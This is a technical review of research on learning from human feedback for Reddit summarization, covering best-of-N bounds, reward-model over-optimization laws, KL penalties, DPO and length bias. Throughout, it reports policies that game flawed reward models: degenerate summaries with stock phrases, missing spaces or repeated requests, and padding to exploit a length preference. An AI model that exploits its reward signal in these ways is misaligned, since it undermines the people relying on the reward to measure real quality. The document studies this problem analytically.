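The derivation treats the ranking as continuous, which is inaccurate if the model often writes the same thing twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula is in general only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-N can at most return the better output every time, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

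They also proved that the formula is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely output. This bound is usually tiny for summaries. If the most likely summary has 35 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 60%, δ is about 2 in 100 million, and the error at N = 512 is at most about 0.01 nats. The figures in the 2020 paper should therefore be close to exact, except on posts where the model gave nearly all the probability to one summary.

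Stiennon and colleagues found that when best-of-N and PPO reached the same average score, people judged their summaries to be about equally good, but the PPO policy was much further from the supervised model in KL divergence. Best-of-N becomes impractical long before it gets as far as PPO did, because reaching 18 nats would take about 180 million samples per post.

### Optimizing ROUGE instead

Best-of-N is a fair way to compare measures as targets because it uses only the order in which each measure ranks the summaries, so ROUGE and a reward model can be compared even though they score on different scales. Stiennon and colleagues sampled summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model and selected the best of up to 2,048 according to each of four measures: ROUGE, the two final reward models, and an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model. Labelers then judged the selected summaries.

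Selecting by ROUGE stopped helping sooner than selecting by any of the reward models, and its best result was substantially worse. Quality also fell much faster after the peak. This happened even though ROUGE is computed from the poster's own summary, which none of the reward models could use. The experiment supports what Böhm and colleagues had found in a much smaller test on news articles. It also shows that over-optimization happens with fixed formulas as well as learned rewards, and that a learned reward can be optimized further before quality falls.

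### A formula for the rise and fall

Measuring these curves precisely with human judgments would take a very large number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, and the team used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and measured how the gold score changed.

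The paper illustrates the effect with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it scored a description of a tornado highest, and the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000, its top answer was about potholes, which the gold model scored above "A sponge". This shows that the gold model, which stands in for the truth in this experiment, is itself a flawed reward model.

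Averaged over many prompts, the gold score followed a smooth curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Relative to the starting policy, the gold score was

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty). Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimization reduces it.

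The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. Putting these distances into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/4β | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
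| Distance d where the whole gain is lost | α/β | e^(α/β) |
| KL divergence there, compared with the peak | 4 times | about 7.4 times |

(A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score for best-of-N, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning formula is less well supported. The team chose it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse, and it can't be right very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

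Larger proxies had a smaller β, so policies could gain more from them before quality declined. Policy size mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters had less to gain than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

### Why quality falls and doesn't just level off

Random error in the reward model can't explain the decline. Suppose the score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high score then selects for both quality and noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of each point gained in score is a gain in quality. Quality rises by less than the score, but it still rises whenever the score does.

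Quality falls because the reward model eventually gives high scores to bad text. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may learn that longer is always better and keep rewarding extra length after it has stopped helping. The 250-nat summaries fit this explanation well. Including a request for help improves a summary of most of these posts, but the policy had learned to include several in a row.

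### The KL penalty as early stopping

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy's summaries close to text that the reward model can score accurately. Gao and colleagues tested whether it does this better than stopping training earlier. They trained policies with various penalties and compared their gold scores at the same KL divergence.

The penalty made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given KL divergence. A policy with a strong penalty followed the same curve as one without and stopped earlier on it, so ending the unpenalized run at that point would have worked as well. The penalty did raise the proxy's score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments.

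They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default PPO settings. The 2020 experiment can't confirm or refute it, because it varied the penalty but didn't compare it with early stopping. Even if the result holds generally, a penalty is still convenient, because it can keep a policy from moving further without anyone having to choose when to end training.

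But a penalty doesn't set a fixed limit on how far the policy moves. The two failed runs by Huang and colleagues, whose summaries GPT-3.5 rarely preferred to the reference summaries, used the same β of 0.05 as the 2020 study. One of them ended at 85 nats, where the penalty subtracts more than 4 points, but the reward model's scores had risen by more than that. The summaries had lost the spaces between words, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

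In both runs, the policy and the reward model each had only 1 billion parameters. On existing pairs of summaries, reward models of this size agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance, while those with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters did so 73% and 77% of the time. A policy optimized against such a weak reward model was unlikely to produce summaries GPT-3.5 would prefer. The same β can evidently be safe with one reward model and far too low with another, so it makes sense to monitor the KL divergence itself and read samples during training.

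### Over-optimization without a reward model

Overoptimization also occurs with DPO, even though DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed this on the TL;DR comparisons in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of three sizes with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of β for each, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the reference summaries.

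With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When β was low, most runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. Models with 1 billion parameters began to decline almost immediately, while larger ones held up better.

IPO was the least prone to over-optimization. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected summaries widens, so training keeps pushing the policy to widen it, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap and rises beyond it. With IPO, the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no decline.

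Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in predicting labelers' choices was clearly related to the win rate, so someone tuning DPO would have to judge actual summaries to know when to stop.

Rafailov and colleagues also found that Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-N, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The results are therefore good evidence that win rates rise and then fall as d increases, but they don't show which of these two formulas is better.

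### How much optimization a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimization, but they had no clean formula for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model. In this model, each possible response has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and only a share p of responses is suitable for a given prompt.

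There are two limits on how much a policy can gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the comparisons reveal nothing about the rest. At best, the policy picks the best of those 2pM, and the best of n draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean. Separately, a policy that stays within K nats of its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K). Together these give

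gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Once K exceeds the logarithm of the number of comparisons, moving further can't raise the ceiling on true quality, though it can still raise the proxy's score. The KL budget should therefore grow with that logarithm, so doubling the comparisons adds only about 0.7 nats. If p were 1, collecting ten times as many comparisons as the 2020 study's 65,000 would raise the ceiling by about 9%, and the increase would be larger for smaller p.

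To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the value of N at which best-of-N had the highest gold score. With a 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these values, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. This N clearly grows slowly with M, but the square root is hard to confirm for this proxy because a line in log M explained almost as much, 99.0%. The tests did favor the square root for larger proxies. The pattern also held when the labels were noisy and a third of them contradicted the gold model.

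The experiment used no human labels and trained no policy with reinforcement learning. Its result also can't be used to set a safe KL limit, in nats, for a PPO run. Some of PPO's KL divergence comes from changes unrelated to the reward, so its safe limit may be quite different from that of best-of-N.

### What helps

Training a reward model on new comparisons helps more than repeating old ones. In one test by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on 2,000 comparisons had an average loss of 0.686, barely better than the 0.693 from guessing. Going through the same comparisons four times reduced the loss only to 0.684, while a single pass through 8,000 different ones reduced it to 0.655. Repeating the data also did not improve the gold score after optimization.

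How far the reward can be pushed probably also depends on which summaries people compare. After training policies against the earlier reward model, Stiennon and colleagues collected 4,256 comparisons between pairs of summaries from the 9.4-nat policy and 4,037 from the 19-nat policy. They added these to the final reward model's training data, which then included the kind of text that optimization produces. The team didn't train a version without these comparisons, so the effect of adding them is unknown.

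Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much such updates could achieve. If a policy covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an additional gain of βd log k. At the distance where a single stage would peak, the gold score is βd, so two stages would raise it by 69% and four by 139%. These figures are very optimistic because they depend on each new reward model being as useful as the first and on the distances adding up. Under those assumptions, quality would increase without limit as long as people kept labeling. Gao and colleagues expected the prediction to fail beyond some number of stages and didn't test it.

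Another approach is to score each summary with an ensemble of reward models and combine the scores cautiously, for example by using the lowest. A policy then gains little from exploiting a flaw that only one of the models has. Aouad and colleagues cite this as a way to reduce over-optimization. They also cite a 2023 paper by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, which concluded that ensembles mitigate the problem but do not eliminate it. An ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its models make, and such mistakes are likely when the models are trained on the same comparisons.

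## Comparing the models with human summaries and with larger models

The study's final human-feedback models stayed much closer to the supervised models than did the policy whose summaries had turned into stock phrases. To measure summary quality, Stiennon and colleagues had the models summarize held-out Reddit posts, and labelers chose between each summary and the poster's own TL;DR. The researchers excluded 1,913 held-out posts that they had used to choose between models during development.

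### Win rates against the posters' summaries

| Model | Win rate against the reference summaries |
|---|---|
| Supervised, about 13 billion parameters | 43% |
| Human-feedback, 1.3 billion parameters | 61% |
| Human-feedback, 6.7 billion parameters | about 70% |

Labelers preferred the Reddit posters' own summaries to those of the large supervised model, but preferred the summaries of both human-feedback models to the posters'. They chose the larger human-feedback model's summary over the poster's about 70% of the time, or about 65% after correcting for length.

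These figures come from separate comparisons with the reference summaries, but the Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough estimate of how often labelers would prefer one model to another. The 1.3-billion-parameter human-feedback model's odds of 61 to 39 are about 2.1 times the large supervised model's odds of 43 to 57, so labelers should prefer the human-feedback model about two times in three. They should prefer the larger human-feedback model to the smaller one about 60% of the time.

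OpenAI's announcement describes the large supervised model as 12B, while the paper's tables list it as 13B, but both labels probably refer to the same model. The tables list 40 layers and a width of 5,120. By the usual rule of thumb, a Transformer, the type of network behind all these models, has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, which comes to 12.6 billion here. The parameters that represent the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens bring the total to roughly 12.85 billion.

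Copying doesn't explain the gains, although it did in 2019. The researchers measured copying by the two-word sequences a summary shared with its post. By this measure, the 6.7-billion-parameter human-feedback model copied 46% of its text, and the supervised model of the same size copied 49%. The smaller human-feedback model copied a little more than its supervised counterpart, 53% against 49%. ROUGE scores were slightly lower for the human-feedback models than for the supervised ones, so a researcher relying on ROUGE would have concluded that human feedback made the summaries slightly worse.

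### Ratings for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality

To find out what had improved, the researchers also had labelers rate summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Coverage was how much of the post's important information the summary included, accuracy was whether the post supported the summary's statements, and coherence was how easy the summary was to read on its own. The overall score could also reflect anything else the labeler thought important. An overall score of 4 meant the summary was acceptable but had a lot of room for improvement.

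The human-feedback models scored higher than the supervised models on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, and the largest gain was in coverage. Every model did well on coherence. Models with better coverage also tended to have better overall scores. Labelers gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter human-feedback model, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the reference summaries. Longer summaries can cover more, so length accounts for part of this improvement.

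One of the rated posts comes from a 20-year-old woman with two jobs. She forgot to give one boss her schedule from the other job, so she has no shifts this week. She wants to know how to redeem herself with a boss who often says employees should be scared of her. The supervised model's summary includes the statement "I have been scheduled for the wrong week", which is false because she wasn't scheduled at all.

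| Summary | Overall | Accuracy | Coherence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The poster's TL;DR | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 6.7B human-feedback model | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.3B human-feedback model | 5 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.7B supervised model | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 6.7B pretrained model | 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| The post's title alone | 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 |

The false statement limited the supervised summary's accuracy score to 5. The poster's own summary did best here and was the only one to mention that the boss is intimidating. The title, "Screwed up with boss... what should I do?", is completely accurate but leaves out nearly everything. A model can easily avoid errors by writing very little, so it is encouraging that the human-feedback models improved on both coverage and accuracy.

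Posters were at a disadvantage when their TL;DRs included facts they had left out of their posts, because labelers could check a summary only against the post. In another example, an 18-year-old man was unsure whether the girl he was dating thought of them as a couple. His TL;DR described their feelings as "obviously mutual" and added that they had taken things slowly because of exams. His post states neither of these things, which is presumably why the labeler gave the TL;DR only 4 for accuracy, though he may have known both to be true. Both human-feedback models got 7 on every scale, while the supervised model just repeated the title and got 2 overall.

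### Comparison with careful writers

People on Reddit write TL;DRs quickly and for free, so a model can write better summaries than theirs without matching a careful writer. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the reference summaries were not of the highest possible quality, so its models had probably not reached human-level performance.

In the later paper *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) hired experienced annotators to write ideal summaries of posts from the TL;DR dataset, with the same 48-token limit. Human evaluators preferred these summaries to the posters' own 72% of the time, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

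This is close to the 70% that the larger human-feedback model achieved in 2020. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that model would win about 48% of comparisons with the annotators. But the two studies used different judges, and neither compared the 2020 model's summaries directly with the annotators'. The annotators also had some help, because each had already compared two model-written summaries of the post and criticized a third before writing their own. The model's summaries may well have been close in quality to a careful writer's, but the 2020 results don't establish this.

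### Why a larger supervised model gained so little

The supervised models learned to imitate the same TL;DRs that served as their opponents. A perfect imitator would write summaries exactly as good as the posters' and win half the time. The large supervised model's 43% was already close to this, as was the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model's 20% share of perfect scores, compared with 23% for the posters. Making these models larger could therefore improve them only slightly. (The limit isn't strict, because sampling at temperature 0 can remove some of the random slips that people make.)

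Another team's results also suggest that size mattered little for imitating the TL;DRs. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained a supervised model with 770 million parameters on the same TL;DRs. They had crowd workers compare its summaries with those OpenAI had released from its 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model. The workers preferred the smaller model's summaries 56% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The models differed in more than size, since the smaller one was a T5, a different type of Transformer, and used a different method to search for likely summaries.

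The human-feedback models were trained with about 65,000 judgments that the supervised models never received. On this dataset, where the example summaries were mediocre, those judgments helped more than a tenfold increase in model size. They may not help as much on a dataset with excellent examples.

OpenAI argued that the procedure was also more cost-effective than using larger models. This is plausible for anyone who needs many summaries, because a model a tenth of the size is much cheaper to run. For a small number of summaries, the thousands of hours of labeling would probably cost more than the larger model, but others can reuse the labels, as Zhao and colleagues did.

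### The missing baseline

A fairer test of imitation would have been to have labelers spend the same amount of time writing good summaries, then train a supervised model on them. Stiennon and colleagues ruled this out as too expensive, which is understandable, since it would have roughly doubled the labeling work. They also argued that comparisons are more likely to be practical for tasks where good examples take a lot of skill or time to produce. That argument is weakest for the task they studied, because most people can write a decent 40-word summary in a few minutes.

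Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, estimate from earlier projects' costs that a human-written example costs one to two times as much as a comparison. At that rate, the 2020 labeling budget would have paid for roughly 32,000 to 65,000 new summaries. Careful work can cost more. Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 on about 6,400 posts, or roughly $6 per post, but this paid for a comparison, a written criticism and a new summary of each post, plus their human evaluations.

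No later experiment fills this gap exactly, but several come close. The simplest is to train a supervised model on only the summaries that labelers preferred. Rafailov and colleagues tried this with GPT-J and found no significant improvement over the ordinary supervised model. In a similar test by Zhao and colleagues, the win rate rose from 45.0% to 51.7%, as judged by an 11-billion-parameter model they had trained on the human comparisons.

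Using both summaries in each comparison worked much better. Zhao and colleagues trained with a method called SLiC, whose main loss is

loss = max( 0, δ − log p(chosen | x) + log p(rejected | x) )

This loss falls to zero once the log probability of the chosen summary exceeds that of the rejected one by the margin δ. A second term keeps the model close to ordinary imitation. With the same human comparisons, SLiC reached a win rate of 82.9%. This figure is inflated, because the model that judged the summaries had also helped the team choose which version of the summarizer to keep. Even so, the gap of more than 30 points suggests that the comparisons helped far more when used to show what made one summary better than another, rather than as a source of examples.

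That doesn't settle how well imitation would work with good examples, because a preferred summary is only the better of two, and both may be poor. When Zhao and colleagues sampled eight summaries of each post from their supervised model, used the judging model to pick the best, and trained on those, the win rate rose considerably, to 65.4%.

Scheurer and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on training with careful examples. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on up to 5,000 summaries written by their annotators. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on revised summaries. To produce each of these, a model used an annotator's criticism of a summary to write five revisions, then selected the one that best addressed the criticism. Training on the selected revisions worked at least as well as training on the annotators' own summaries at every amount of data they tried.

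The best results came from sampling 64 summaries from the GPT-3 model trained on revisions and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. People preferred these summaries to the annotators' about 51% of the time. Imitation alone did not produce summaries as good as the annotators', even with a model more than 13 times the size of the largest 2020 model. But 5,000 examples are probably far fewer than the 2020 budget could have bought, and more might have helped.

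Raghavendra and colleagues tested the trade-off between demonstrations and comparisons over a wider range. They trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on sets of 100 to 20,000 examples, varying the share of each type and using DPO for the comparisons. With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With larger sets, a greater share of comparisons worked better. For summarization, 5,000 examples of which a quarter were demonstrations worked about as well as 20,000 of which three quarters were. With no demonstrations, DPO started from a model that had only been pretrained, and it did poorly.

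However, their demonstrations for this task were the original Reddit TL;DRs, and GPT-4o judged the resulting summaries against other TL;DRs from the same dataset. Imitation could therefore win only about 50% of the time, as in 2020, and training on enough comparisons would be expected to do better.

Careful demonstrations would probably have narrowed the gap in the 2020 study, since the summaries by Scheurer's annotators beat the posters' own about as often as the larger human-feedback model's did. To close the gap, a model would have had to closely match the people it imitated, which the GPT-3 result suggests is difficult with a few thousand examples.

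### Judgments by other people

The people who judged the 2020 models came from the same group whose comparisons had trained the reward model, and they had learned the researchers' idea of a good summary. So their 73% agreement with one another on these evaluations doesn't rule out that the models had adapted to a standard few other people share.

Ratings from Zhao and colleagues' crowd workers provide a partial check. The workers judged summaries that OpenAI had released from its 6.7-billion-parameter human-feedback model, as well as the supervised summaries. The human-feedback summaries averaged 3.61 for quality in one comparison and 3.70 in another, while those from OpenAI's supervised model averaged 3.48 in a third. The human-feedback model scored higher, as in 2020, but the differences are small and come from separate comparisons, none of which included the posters' summaries.

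The first two tests compared OpenAI's human-feedback model with SLiC models that had 770 million parameters. Workers preferred the better SLiC model 66% of the time. The other had learned from a model that scored one summary at a time, as in the 2020 study. Workers preferred it 56% of the time, which was not a significant difference. A much smaller model trained on the same human comparisons could therefore do at least as well as the original, although an 11-billion-parameter model ranked its training samples.

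Another test included the posters' own summaries. For each of 100 posts, three workers each picked the best of four summaries, and the majority choice won.

| Summary | Chosen as best | Average quality | Judged factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poster's TL;DR | 13% | 3.17 | 94.2% |
| Supervised model | 5% | 3.10 | 94.9% |
| Supervised model trained further on its own best summaries | 5% | 3.32 | 94.9% |
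| SLiC model | 73% | 3.82 | 96.6% |

The SLiC model was trained on the preferences of OpenAI's labelers, yet the crowd workers strongly favored its summaries. This is good evidence that the 2020 comparisons captured something other readers also value, although part of that may be length, since the SLiC summaries averaged about 38 words and the posters' averaged 27. The test also supports the 2020 finding that supervised models write summaries of roughly the same quality as the posters'. The further training on selected summaries had seemed very effective when measured with the judging model, but it raised the average rating in this test only modestly.

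### The reproduction and its AI judge

Huang and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with public Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, training each size with four random seeds. They had no labelers, so they gave GPT-3.5 each post with the model's summary and the poster's in random order, and instructed it to choose between them based on accuracy, coverage and coherence.

Win rates rose with model size, except in the two 1-billion-parameter runs that had collapsed from over-optimization. GPT-3.5 chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries over those written by the posters nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter human-feedback model that OpenAI released.

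The reproduction shows that the method doesn't depend on OpenAI's private models or on an undisclosed step in its code. It also confirms that larger models benefit from it more reliably. But the judges were different, so the 80% win rate doesn't establish that people would prefer the summaries that often, or that the new model is better than the 2020 model that won 70% of its comparisons.

Rafailov and colleagues tested how well an AI judge can replace people. They compared summaries from a DPO model, a supervised model and a PPO model sampled at temperature 1 with summaries from the same PPO model at temperature 0. Volunteers judged the pairs, and so did GPT-4, using two prompts. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 judged which summary better covered the important information, and with the other it also judged which was more concise. The table shows how often each judge preferred the listed model.

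| Model compared with PPO at temperature 0 | People | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58% | 47% | 54% |
| Supervised | 43% | 27% | 32% |
| PPO at temperature 1 | 17% | 13% | 12% |

GPT-4 agreed with people on individual pairs of summaries about as often as people agreed with each other. When comparing DPO with PPO, for instance, two people agreed 65% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with a person 67% or 70% of the time, depending on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was a reasonable substitute for human judges.

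The win rates are less reassuring, because GPT-4 with the simple prompt rated PPO above DPO, while people preferred DPO. The researchers had noticed that with this prompt GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and they used the concise prompt for their main results.

Even with the concise prompt, GPT-4 gave the supervised model a win rate of 32% against PPO, compared with 43% from the volunteers. GPT-4 and the volunteers disagreed on 21% of these pairs. For the two win rates to differ by 11 points, people must have preferred the supervised summary in about 16 of every 21 disagreements. GPT-4's errors therefore mostly favored PPO, whereas random errors would have split evenly. The sample was small, at 122 responses, but a judge with this bias would exaggerate the benefit of reinforcement learning. GPT-3.5 may have had a similar bias in the reproduction. Huang and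 colleagues found that win rates rose with summary length, and could not tell whether longer summaries were better or GPT-3.5 was just biased toward them.

An AI judge is therefore more trustworthy for large differences than for small ones. GPT-4 and the volunteers both judged PPO's summaries to be much worse when sampled at temperature 1. GPT-3.5 chose the best reproduced model's summaries over the posters' nearly 80% of the time, so people would probably also prefer the model's, but that figure is a poor estimate of how strong their preference would be.

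## Separating quality from length

Labelers in the 2020 study tended to prefer longer summaries, and reinforcement learning pushed the policies to write them. OpenAI reported that the policies ended up writing up to the 48-token limit. Some of the larger human-feedback model's 70% win rate against the posters' summaries could therefore come from writing longer ones.

The best length for a summary depends on how much the reader values brevity over coverage, so Stiennon and colleagues treated the choice of length as part of the task. To separate this choice from quality, they estimated how often people would have preferred the models' summaries at equal length.

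### The correction

The filter that kept only TL;DRs of 24 to 48 tokens made this estimate possible. A policy's summary could be at most twice as long as the reference, and enough references were about as long as the policies' summaries to compare the two.

Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to their human comparisons. It predicts a labeler's choice from the source of each summary and the ratio of the two lengths:

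log odds of choosing A over B = q_A − q_B + c · log(length of A / length of B)

Here q_A and q_B are constants for the two sources (models or the original posters), and c is the effect of length. Without the last term, this would be the Bradley–Terry formula with one score per source. When the summaries are equally long, the logarithm of the length ratio is zero, so the length-controlled win rate depends only on q_A − q_B.

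Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a model's summaries are 25% longer than the references and win 70% of the time. The log odds of winning are log(0.7/0.3), or 0.847. If c is 1, length contributes log 1.25, or 0.223. Subtracting this leaves 0.624, which corresponds to a win rate of 65%. With c at 1, doubling a summary's length doubles its odds of winning, so if two sources were equally good, a summary twice as long as its rival would win two times in three.

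### Results

Correcting for length lowered the human-feedback models' win rates by about 5 points, according to the paper's main text, which left the 6.7-billion-parameter model at about 65%. That model had been about 20 points above an even split, so length accounts for about a quarter of its lead.

Length explained more of the human-feedback model's lead over the supervised model of the same size, about a third according to a figure caption in the main text. If that supervised model won about 43% of its comparisons with the posters' summaries, as the 13-billion-parameter one did, the lead was 27 points and length explained about 9 of them. Correcting for length lowered the human-feedback model's win rate by only 5 points. The supervised model's win rate would have to rise by the other 4, which would happen if its summaries were shorter than the posters'.

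The researchers also plotted quality at different summary lengths. The larger human-feedback model did better than both the supervised model and the reference summaries across the whole range. This check is useful because it doesn't reduce the effect of length to one number.

### What the correction assumes

The regression uses the same c for every source, but labelers may value ten extra tokens more from a model that uses them to add a fact than from one that repeats itself. In the study's ratings of news summaries, an extra 100 characters was associated with a gain of 0.14 to 1.28 points on the seven-point scale, depending on the source. If the human-feedback model used extra words better than most sources did, the shared c understates how much length helped it, and the correction should have been larger.

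Even with the right c for every source, the regression can't separate padding from coverage. In the beach-date example, the poster's TL;DR has 21 words and the human-feedback summary has 28. The longer summary usefully mentions the cycling but also ends with "Thanks!", and the regression counts both only as length. The human-feedback models improved most in coverage, so the correction probably removes some real quality along with the padding.

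The 65% is also a hypothetical estimate. To write shorter summaries, the policy would have had to leave things out or phrase them more tightly, and the regression can't predict how well it would have done so. A direct test would have required training policies to write at several set lengths and collecting new comparisons.

The overlap in lengths was also uneven. The policies wrote close to the limit, so their summaries matched a reference in length mostly when the poster had also written a long TL;DR. Those posters may have been more careful than others or had more complicated stories. The policies rarely wrote short summaries, so the estimate for those depends on extrapolation from other lengths and sources.

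The 65% is therefore a rough estimate. But the effect of length on the log odds would have to be nearly four times the regression's estimate to explain the larger model's whole lead over the reference summaries, and an error that large seems unlikely.

### The reward model's own preference

The policies learned to write long summaries because the reward model scored them highly. The clearest evidence of this bias comes from a test in which labelers edited summaries to improve them. The table shows how often people and the reward models preferred the edited version, using figures from the paper's appendix.

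| Judge | Edits that shortened the summary | Edits that lengthened it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.2% | 88.6% |
| 1.3B reward model | 63.6% | 86.8% |
| 6.7B reward model | 66.0% | 89.2% |

The main text and the appendix give slightly different figures for shortening edits. In the main text, the figures are 62.6% for the larger reward model and 76.4% for people, a gap of 14 points, compared with 10 in the appendix.

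People also accepted shortening edits less often than lengthening ones. They may have liked length for its own sake, or the shortening edits may have been smaller improvements. But the gap in acceptance rates was nearly twice as large for the larger reward model, at 23 percentage points compared with 12 for people.

This extra bias is harder to detect in ordinary pairs. When both summaries came from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, labelers chose the longer one 56.9% of the time and the larger reward model chose it 60.3% of the time, but random mistakes pull the labelers' figure toward 50%. If each label has about an 83% chance of being right, as their agreement rate suggests, labelers who made no random mistakes would have chosen the longer summary about 60% of the time. On these pairs, the reward model may simply have learned the labelers' preference without their noise. Noise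 can't explain the result for shortening edits, because people accepted those edits more often than the reward model did, and random mistakes would have lowered their acceptance rate.

### Length in the reproduction

Huang and colleagues found that the preferred summaries in OpenAI's released comparisons had a median length of 32 tokens, compared with 30 for the rejected ones. PPO apparently exploited even this small difference, since their policies also wrote longer summaries than the supervised models.

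They plotted win rates against the logarithm of the ratio of summary length to reference length, the same quantity used in the 2020 regression. The PPO models beat the supervised models at every length ratio. This supports the 2020 conclusion that length explains only part of the improvement, although the judge was GPT-3.5, which may favor longer summaries.

The researchers also tested reward whitening, an optional step that rescales the rewards for individual tokens within each batch. It made the summaries shorter and lowered the win rate, but at any given length ratio, models trained with and without whitening did about equally well. Whitening therefore lowered the win rate mainly by making the summaries shorter, which the overall win rates alone would not have shown.

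Whitening probably has this effect because it can turn a reward of zero into a small penalty for each additional token. It divides each reward's distance from the batch average by the standard deviation, but leaves the average unchanged. For example, if a 40-token summary receives a score of 2 at its last token and zero at the others, the average reward is 0.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.31. After whitening, the last token's reward is about 6.3 and each of the others gets about −0.11.

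### How much of the gain is length on other tasks

Length can matter much more when answers can be longer. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to general questions. Stack ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes, and RLCD contains computer-generated preferences between chatbot replies.

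To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, the team sorted answers into 20-token bands and calculated how much PPO raised the reward within each band. They also trained policies with a reward that ignored content:

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

This reward is highest when an answer has exactly L tokens, a target the researchers set for each dataset. AI judges then compared each method's answers with the supervised model's.

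| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight supervised answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before and after PPO had similar lengths. The 2020 filter was meant to prevent this problem. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more, and the share rose to 15%.

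The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets. The judges' preference for long answers can't fully explain this, because on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the supervised model produced longer text than the length-only policy but won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty helped by ruling out repetitive filler, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Without the penalty, the length-only policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

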